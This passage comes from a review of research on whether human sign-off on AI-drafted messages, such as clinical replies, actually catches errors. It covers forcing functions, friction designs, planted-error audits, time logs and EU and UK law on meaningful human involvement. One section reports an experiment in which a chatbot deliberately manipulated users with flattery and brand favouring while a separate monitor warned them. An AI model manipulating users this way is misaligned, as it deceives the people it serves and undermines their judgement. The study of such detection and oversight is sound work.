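| Unlocked by engagement | 28.0 | 17.4 | 44.2% |
| Unlocked by delay | 27.6 | 20.3 | 44.7% |

The engagement group judged the passages faster than the other two groups, but was not significantly better at finding flaws. Across the whole experiment, people recognised only 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages they saw (49%), even though they had the sources in front of them and judging the passages was their only task at that point.

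When people in the engagement group spotted a flaw, they correctly identified its type more often than people in the ordinary chatbot group did (90% against 78%). They also did better than the delay group (84%), but that difference just missed statistical significance. Thinking first may have helped people understand the evidence better, but it didn't make them notice more flaws.

The ordinary chatbot group is a poor comparison for measuring the effect of the lock. It never had the coaching version, so any difference from that group could come from the coaching. The delay group is a fairer comparison, but Su and colleagues recruited it separately, after the other groups had finished, and 14 of its 94 members never got their scheduled unlock because of a software fault.

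The delay group's records do show that a timer can run out before people have done much work. Of the 60 people whose writing version unlocked before they finished, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had an empty page. Capio's compulsory review period for AI notes could also run out before the user has reviewed the note.

The experiment also differed slightly from a review gate. People did their thinking while writing the essay, then judged separate passages based on the same evidence, and nothing forced them to read those passages carefully. A doctor who writes a line of advice would immediately use it to judge a draft reply to the same message, and might benefit more.

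Time pressure could reduce that benefit. Su and colleagues cite Zhi and colleagues (2026), who found that early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. If that holds for clinical messages, making doctors think before seeing the AI draft could worsen their critical thinking in the busiest clinics.

### A forcing question against a "Proceed" button

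Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a test of a checkbox. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five office writing tasks. For each task, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), and the errors carried over into the drafts.

After reading each plan and draft, people passed one of four gates, depending on their group:

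- A plain "Proceed" button.
- A question asking what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. People could choose from a list or write their own answer.
- A "what if" exercise, in which people named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Both exercises, one after the other.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error. People who had answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors, and those who had done the "what if" exercise missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had just clicked "Proceed".

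One kind of forced thinking did better than another, but the raw results don't show that either worked better than a click. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. This contradicts the raw figures, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate.

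One possible explanation is that the second analysis reversed its accuracy scale, counting inaccurate answers as accurate. It reports higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw figures show lower accuracy on them. If so, the assumptions question did beat the button by a significant margin, but the published results don't settle this.

The "Proceed" group also did more than people who tick a real checkbox. They twice rated how ready the AI's work was for use, wrote feedback on it, and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. A person who can tick a box and leave has much less reason to look for errors, so people given only the button would probably have done worse.

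Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a forcing question might work. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumptions question prompted them to return to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed it had access to information that wasn't in the source document. Several others went back to source material they had ignored.

In the main experiment, people rated the combined version of the exercises the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce missed errors compared with any other version.

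### What a direct checkbox trial would need

None of the experiments described here compared people who ticked a box reading "I have reviewed this" with people who reviewed the same AI drafts without a checkbox. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two groups of doctors identical drafts with planted errors, adding the checkbox for one group, and comparing the detection rates. A third group could write a line of advice before seeing each draft.

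A trial of a mandatory review checkbox would need more doctors than the study of AI-drafted messages in which 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the bad drafts. Suppose doctors catch a third of errors without the checkbox and half with it. With one planted error per doctor, the trial would need roughly 140 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller improvement would require many more doctors.

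### When the effort goes into the interface

Friction can make people work harder without making them think more about the content. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six ways of making a chatbot harder to use. All 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of the six, with an ordinary chatbot, and unaided.

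The researchers measured workload, time, memory and how strongly people felt that the writing was their own. They didn't measure whether anyone caught errors, so their results show only how involved people were in the writing. The table gives the increase in sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, on a five-point scale.

| Friction | Increase in ownership |
|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 |
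| The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is about half its length | 1.92 |
| The chatbot writes one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| The reply disappears after 15 seconds and the user must reveal it again | 1.21 |
| The user drafts a response before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| The user must hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

Every friction increased people's workload and sense of ownership. The chatbot that asked questions also improved memory the most. People later recalled 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and about twice that with the one that asked questions.

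Drafting a response first, the closest of the six to a classic forcing function, did not improve recall. Some participants gave the chatbot their first thoughts and asked it to turn them into the finished text. This was a small study of short paragraphs, but it is a reason not to assume that people who make an honest attempt first will stay attentive afterwards.

A doctor's sense of ownership also doesn't show that they checked the message. They may take more care over a message that feels like their own, or they may read it as leniently as people read their own writing.

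The frictions that restricted access to the text most clearly diverted people's effort from examining it. One participant described being occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when the reply vanished. Holding down four keys kept people's hands busy but didn't require them to think about the text.

Some participants also found ways around the rules. One reached the 20-word minimum by padding ordinary requests with repeated letters, much as the Saudi doctors typed "CCCC" to get past their alerts. Another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Both did this within an hour, in a study where they had little to gain by hurrying.

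A paragraph took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and the most time-consuming friction, the minimum prompt length, added 3.41 minutes. With all six frictions, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. People at work would have little reason to use a drafting tool that was slower than writing the message themselves.

### A failure in psychiatric decisions

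The most important negative result comes from an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the decisions of 373 participants. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

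That experiment had nearly twice as many participants as the one about meals, and its subject is much closer to the decisions that hospitals worry about. Its results are a good reason not to treat forcing functions as a general cure for automation bias.

Both results could be right. A forcing function helps when a person's own answer is better than the AI's wrong one. In the meal experiment, people working alone chose the right ingredient on about half the questions the AI got wrong, so they had some knowledge of their own to rely on. The risk of violence is harder to judge. If a person's first impression has the same bias as the AI's recommendation, comparing the two will only reassure them.

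The same problem would arise with some AI drafts. One of the planted errors in the study of 20 doctors was outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A doctor who didn't know that the advice had changed could write their own answer first, see that the draft agreed, and send it with more confidence.

### Making errors easier to see

Another approach is to direct people to the part of the text that may be wrong, much as a clinical alert does.

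Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this kind of warning for manipulation rather than factual errors. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. In some groups it displayed a warning when it detected a tactic, and in others it explained the tactics beforehand. In half of the groups with either kind of help, people also had to write a response.

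Without any help, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings shown when manipulation was detected cut this to 53.7%. When people had to answer the warning in writing, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the rate with no help or with the warning alone. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a written response.

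A required reply therefore added no detectable benefit to a warning that was already specific and well timed. Similarly, in the warfarin trial in Philadelphia, an alert that required an answer did no better than a passive one. A modest effect in either direction is still possible, though, because each group had so few people.

The warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, so an organisation that counted flags would have concluded that the warnings had no effect.

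Labelling content may be too weak to make people examine it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. A notice that AI wrote a draft is a similar label.

Some evidence supports expressing doubt in the text. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance and reported that first-person expressions of uncertainty, the AI's critiques of its own output, and explanations designed to help people verify it can all reduce overreliance. But in the meal experiment, showing how unsure the AI was did not work significantly better than an explanation alone. A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show the reader which part to check.

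The effort of checking may explain why only some kinds of help work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. By that reasoning, a link from a dose in a draft to the matching line in the patient's chart would help more than a paragraph about why the AI chose that dose.

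*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) compared making people think harder about AI suggestions with making the suggestions easier to check. In the experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got an AI suggestion, with a full explanation, a partial one that left them to work out the rest, or none. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely with a full one.

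### What highlighting can miss

How much highlighting helps depends on how many errors the software finds. In the earlier example, 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors, and a reviewer working unaided catches a third of them, or about 17. Suppose the software highlights 37% of the errors, roughly the share of notes with omissions that one automated check flagged in the research by Fox and colleagues. If the reviewer corrects 90% of the highlighted errors but stops reading the rest of the text carefully and misses all the others, the total corrected is still about 17.

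The reviewer would then catch 50 × 0.37 × 0.9 = 16.65, or again about 17. The highlighting would only have changed which errors got through. If the reviewer kept reading the unmarked text as carefully as before, they would catch about 27. The benefit depends on whether people treat unmarked text as safe, so a good trial would have to measure errors in the unmarked parts separately.

False alarms can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a live fact-checking device's mistakes could turn people away from accurate information. And software can't highlight an omission, so it would have to list missing facts separately.

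### From an hour's experiment to months of work

These experiments were short. The one about meals took 15 minutes on average, and most of the others took about an hour. Su and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effects they found would last. People's attention to security warnings fell within days, and they could also stop paying attention to a forcing question that never changes. After a few weeks, a doctor asked to write a line of advice before seeing each draft might just enter a stock phrase.

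Errors were also much more common in these experiments than they should be at work. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the scored meal questions, three of the five writing plans and half of the passages about the four-day week. People in such experiments soon learn that they will often find errors if they look, whereas a doctor who finds one serious error in 20 drafts gets far less encouragement to keep looking.

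The volunteers had no queue of patients and couldn't refuse to use the interface. The time and effort a forcing function takes would matter to workers, who can refuse. If writing a line of advice took 15 seconds, it would use up three-quarters of the 20 seconds that each AI draft saved at the New York health system.

That could still be worthwhile. For 1,000 drafts, the extra time would come to a little over four hours. If it raised the detection rate from a third to a half, reviewers would catch about eight more of the 50 serious errors, or one for every extra half hour of review. Many hospitals would accept that, but a doctor with 60 unanswered messages would notice the delay on every draft while almost never seeing the benefit.

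Forcing functions might help experts more than these experiments suggest, at least on cases they know how to handle. Doctors and lawyers know far more about their work than online volunteers know about the carbohydrate content of a meal, so they can form an opinion faster and are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

The experiments probably overstate how much a forcing function would achieve after six months of daily use. Their negative results are more likely to hold in practice, because a timer or required reply that doesn't help a rested, paid volunteer find more errors in the first hour is unlikely to help a tired doctor who has seen it a thousand times.

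## How can an organisation tell whether its reviews are real?

A hospital that requires a tick on every AI draft needs evidence besides the ticks to find out whether anyone checked the drafts. Each tick proves only that someone clicked, though the attached login usually shows whom to hold responsible for the message.

### Is an unread signature better than none?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human review can do harm if the review doesn't work. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Of these, 20 restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed that a person must keep discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful". None of those 7 defined "meaningful" precisely, and Green found no policy that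 required agencies to test whether people could oversee an algorithm before the agencies adopted it.

Green cites evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring review reassures the public without making a faulty algorithm safe, and an agency can adopt a tool it should have fixed or rejected. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the result.

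Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Most of the studies that Green cites concern scores and predictions, where the reviewer may have no more information than the algorithm. A doctor replying to their own patient often has far more information than the drafting software. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the 20 primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the bad drafts, which is a reason to think the argument applies to AI drafts too.

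The main reply to Green is that a recorded signature is useful even if it doesn't improve the review. A patient who receives dangerous advice can find out who approved it. The hospital can then check that doctor's other messages, and a regulator can count how many drafts one person approved in an hour.

These benefits come after the mistake, though, and they depend on what the organisation does with the record. If 13 of 20 doctors miss the same error, disciplining the one whose patient was harmed won't fix the problem. Green would require an agency's leaders to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will do the reviewing, and monitoring would follow once the tool is in use.

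### What the law requires beyond a click

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight, but they don't apply yet. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to reject the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

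Both articles were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

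Many drafting tools may never come under these articles. Capio's AI scribe, for example, is a class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, according to *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products generally cover only those that an outside body must assess.

Data protection law already applies, but only to significant decisions about people, such as refusing a benefit or rejecting a job applicant. A reply about a sore elbow probably isn't such a decision. The legal tests are still useful because regulators and courts have had to decide when a person's involvement is real.

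The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and the restriction still applies if a company adds a token reviewer. In a 2023 case about drivers Uber had dismissed, the company argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found these reviews to be "only a symbolic act".

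A much larger Uber case is less useful for deciding what counts as a review. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced that the Dutch regulator had fined the company €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions*, a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Uber has appealed.

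Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists five criteria in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table pairs each criterion with evidence an organisation could collect. The ICO asks for a record of how the person took part, but the specific suggestions in the second column are not the ICO's.

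| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision while it can still change | Times of review and release |
| Can influence the outcome | Cases in which a reviewer changed it |
| Has discretion and authority to alter it | Written authority, and no penalty for disagreeing |
| Has training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Training records and test results |
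| Takes the relevant data into account | Logs of source records opened, and planted errors caught |

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. An organisation can still use spot checks to test its reviewers.

The ICO has also found employers who wrongly believed their reviews were real. Most of the employers it studied thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies the candidates the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate. The manager's average review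 time would hide the problem, because the careful reviews would raise the average.

Organisations have a reason to overstate how thorough their reviews are. British law gives people the right to contest a solely automated decision and to have a person intervene. As Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. In its response to the ICO's draft, the American privacy group EPIC warned of a loophole in which a person presses a button while the system "makes all the meaningful decisions". Under the ICO's criteria, pressing the button wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but someone would have to show that the person did nothing more.

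The criteria are not final. In August 2026 the ICO was still preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

### What time logs revealed at Cigna

Time logs are most useful for exposing reviews that can't have happened. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the health insurer Cigna. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a Cigna doctor for denial on medical grounds.

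Insurance rules in many American states require a doctor to review such denials. Cigna's doctors signed them electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At one minute per claim, reviewing them would have taken about 2,000 hours, but a full-time employee works roughly 350 hours in two months. These figures are enough to conclude that most of the claims got no individual review, even without knowing how fast the doctor reads.

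Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could use the system to reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. A former executive who helped create PXDX told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims.

The case supports both Green and the reply to Green. The denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which made an automated process look like a medical judgement. But Cigna also counted the denials under each doctor's name, and without that count the journalists could not have shown how little time the doctors spent. Cigna had this information all along and sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases, but it did not use the information to check whether the reviews were real.

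Appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. One patient, a doctor, appealed after Cigna rejected a claim for a $350 vitamin D test as unnecessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

PXDX used a fixed list rather than generative AI, and its doctors approved denials rather than drafts. But the same calculation would work for a checkbox on AI drafts, as long as the software records the time of each tick. A doctor who approves 300 messages in an hour spends an average of at most 12 seconds on each, while a 160-word draft takes about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Knowing a case well could explain one quick approval, but it could not explain hundreds in a row.

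### What the other logs can and can't show

A plausible review time is weak evidence of a careful review, because a draft can stay open while the doctor answers the phone. At Capio, managers can monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer notes, but the recorded editing time includes pauses. Edit logs show that someone changed the text, but the final version may still be wrong. Logs of which records a reviewer opened may be better evidence, because a doctor who opens the patient's medication list before approving a dose has at least had the right information on screen.

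Approval rates are harder to interpret, because most drafts may deserve approval. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendations. Green notes that some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But a target for disagreement would encourage reviewers to change correct drafts.

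Managers can use logs to see where to look, but they may have to ask staff why a problem occurs. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, learned this when it examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of them caused nearly half of all overrides.

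The most common alert was a reminder to verify the medicines a patient took at home, which staff overrode 99% of the time. It could appear when a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished checking the list, so the problem was the order of the work. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. The team found no fault in its programming. They connected the rise to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19, only after interviewing staff. A sudden fall in the time doctors spend on AI drafts could also have an ordinary cause, such as shorter drafts.

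### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch them, and airports have done this for years. Passing a thousand harmless bags doesn't show whether a security screener is looking carefully. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots the threat and presses a button, the machine shows that it was artificial. If the screener doesn't respond in time, the machine reports a miss.

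Laboratory research suggests that seeing more threats could keep screeners alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling packed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Rarity had mainly made people less willing to report a target, so making targets common also produced more false alarms.

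The evidence from working airports is less encouraging. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analysed four months of screeners' responses to projected artificial threats. Detection was worse in long shifts with heavy baggage traffic, where it began to decline within ten minutes. The artificial threats evidently didn't keep the screeners fully alert. They may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group working without them.

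Reading a message is a different task from searching an X-ray, so these results apply to AI drafts only by analogy.

### Planting errors in AI drafts

A hospital could adapt the method as follows:

1. Staff collect mistakes that the AI has actually made, including omissions, from doctors' corrections and patients' complaints.
2. The software puts one of these mistakes into a small share of drafts, say one in 50, and keeps the original version.
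3. The doctor reviews the draft as usual and clicks to send it.
4. The software holds the message and records whether the doctor corrected the planted mistake.
5. The doctor sees the result, then checks and sends a version without the mistake.

Axon's planted errors for police reports are too obvious to show how many believable mistakes officers would miss.

Suppose the hospital plants 30 errors and its doctors catch nine. The detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. If 1,000 ordinary drafts contain 50 serious errors, the doctors could be releasing 26 to 42 of them. The hospital can conclude that its doctors probably miss more than half of errors like these, but it can't tell whether new training has raised the detection rate from 25% to 35%.

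The table shows how the estimate improves if doctors keep catching 30%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 80 | 24 | 21% to 41% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |

The hospital would therefore need to plant about 50 more errors to know the rate to within ten percentage points, and about 290 more to know it to within five. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many errors.

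At one planted error per 50 drafts, 320 errors require 16,000 drafts. Twenty doctors who each handle 20 drafts a day would finish them in 40 working days. One doctor would need 800 working days, or more than three years, so the method can measure a department but not rank its members. Airports have a similar problem, and Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling results to get enough data to judge a screener.

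The hospital should also report the rate for each type of error. The nine catches might be eight out of 15 wrong doses and one out of 15 omissions. An overall rate of 30% would not show that doctors were missing nearly all the omissions.

Checking real errors would be less artificial than planting errors, but it would take much more work. An auditor would have to compare each original draft and final message with the patient's records. At an error rate of 5%, finding 320 real errors would mean auditing 6,400 drafts, which would take 480 hours at 4.5 minutes each. A smaller audit would still be useful for checking whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

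### How planted errors can go wrong

The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. The fake gun exists only on the screener's display, but a planted wrong dose is in a message meant for a patient. The software may fail to hold the message, or a doctor may copy the text into another system. A doctor who believes the false dose could repeat it to the patient by phone before clicking Send. Holding a message while the doctor corrects it delays the reply, so the hospital should never plant errors in urgent replies.

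Using invented patients would remove most of this danger. The hospital could put their messages in the doctors' ordinary queue, with matching charts, and nothing would reach a real person. But a doctor may notice that a patient has no history at the clinic and read the draft more carefully than usual.

Reviewers can also learn what planted errors look like. If most are wrong doses, doctors will check the doses and skim the rest, and the detection rate will rise while real omissions still get through. Planting errors from a large and changing collection of real AI mistakes would make the pattern harder to learn. It is especially important to include omissions, which an organisation might be tempted to leave out because they are harder to plant convincingly.

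Staff can game any number that managers monitor. Doctors could warn each other about a planted message, or rewrite every draft so thoroughly that most planted errors disappear by chance. The hospital should also count how often reviewers make correct drafts worse. Gaming becomes more likely if a low score can affect someone's pay. The hospital should tell staff that it plants errors and what it will do with the results, but not which drafts contain the errors.

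### A trial of the checkbox itself

A detection rate of 30% doesn't show whether the checkbox helps, because the doctors might catch 30% without it. Even if the rate rises after the hospital introduces the checkbox, the cause could be better training or a change in the drafts.

To rule these out, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to two versions of the same drafting tool that differ only in whether they have the checkbox. Both groups would get the same training and be equally responsible for what they send. Each doctor should keep one version throughout, since switching could interrupt the habits the trial is meant to study.

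With invented patients, both groups could review the same drafts with the same planted errors. The doctors should get no feedback on these drafts until the trial ends, because regular feedback might make both groups more careful and hide any effect of the checkbox.

The trial should last at least six months, and its main result should be the detection rate in the last ten weeks. A checkbox might help in the first week because it is new, and in a short trial that effect could look like a lasting benefit. Comparing the first ten weeks with the last ten would show whether an early gain faded.

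Suppose doctors without the checkbox catch 30% of errors, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. If every result were independent, each group would need about 350 flawed drafts. But some doctors are more careful than others, so 20 results from one doctor are less informative than one result from each of 20 doctors. If each doctor reviews 20 flawed drafts during the final ten weeks, and results from the same doctor have a modest correlation of 0.1, the number of drafts needed rises by a factor of 1 + (19 × 0.1) = 2.9, to just over 1,000. Each group would then need about 51 doctors.

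If both groups then caught 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about seven percentage points either side of zero. The hospital could rule out a large benefit from the checkbox, but not a gain of three or four points. The hospital should also record review time and unnecessary changes to correct drafts, in case any gain comes from doctors rewriting everything.

Researchers could randomly assign police officers to sign AI-drafted reports under either the usual statement or one that also tells them to compare each described action with the video. Both groups would sign, so the test could run even where the law requires a signature, as California's does.
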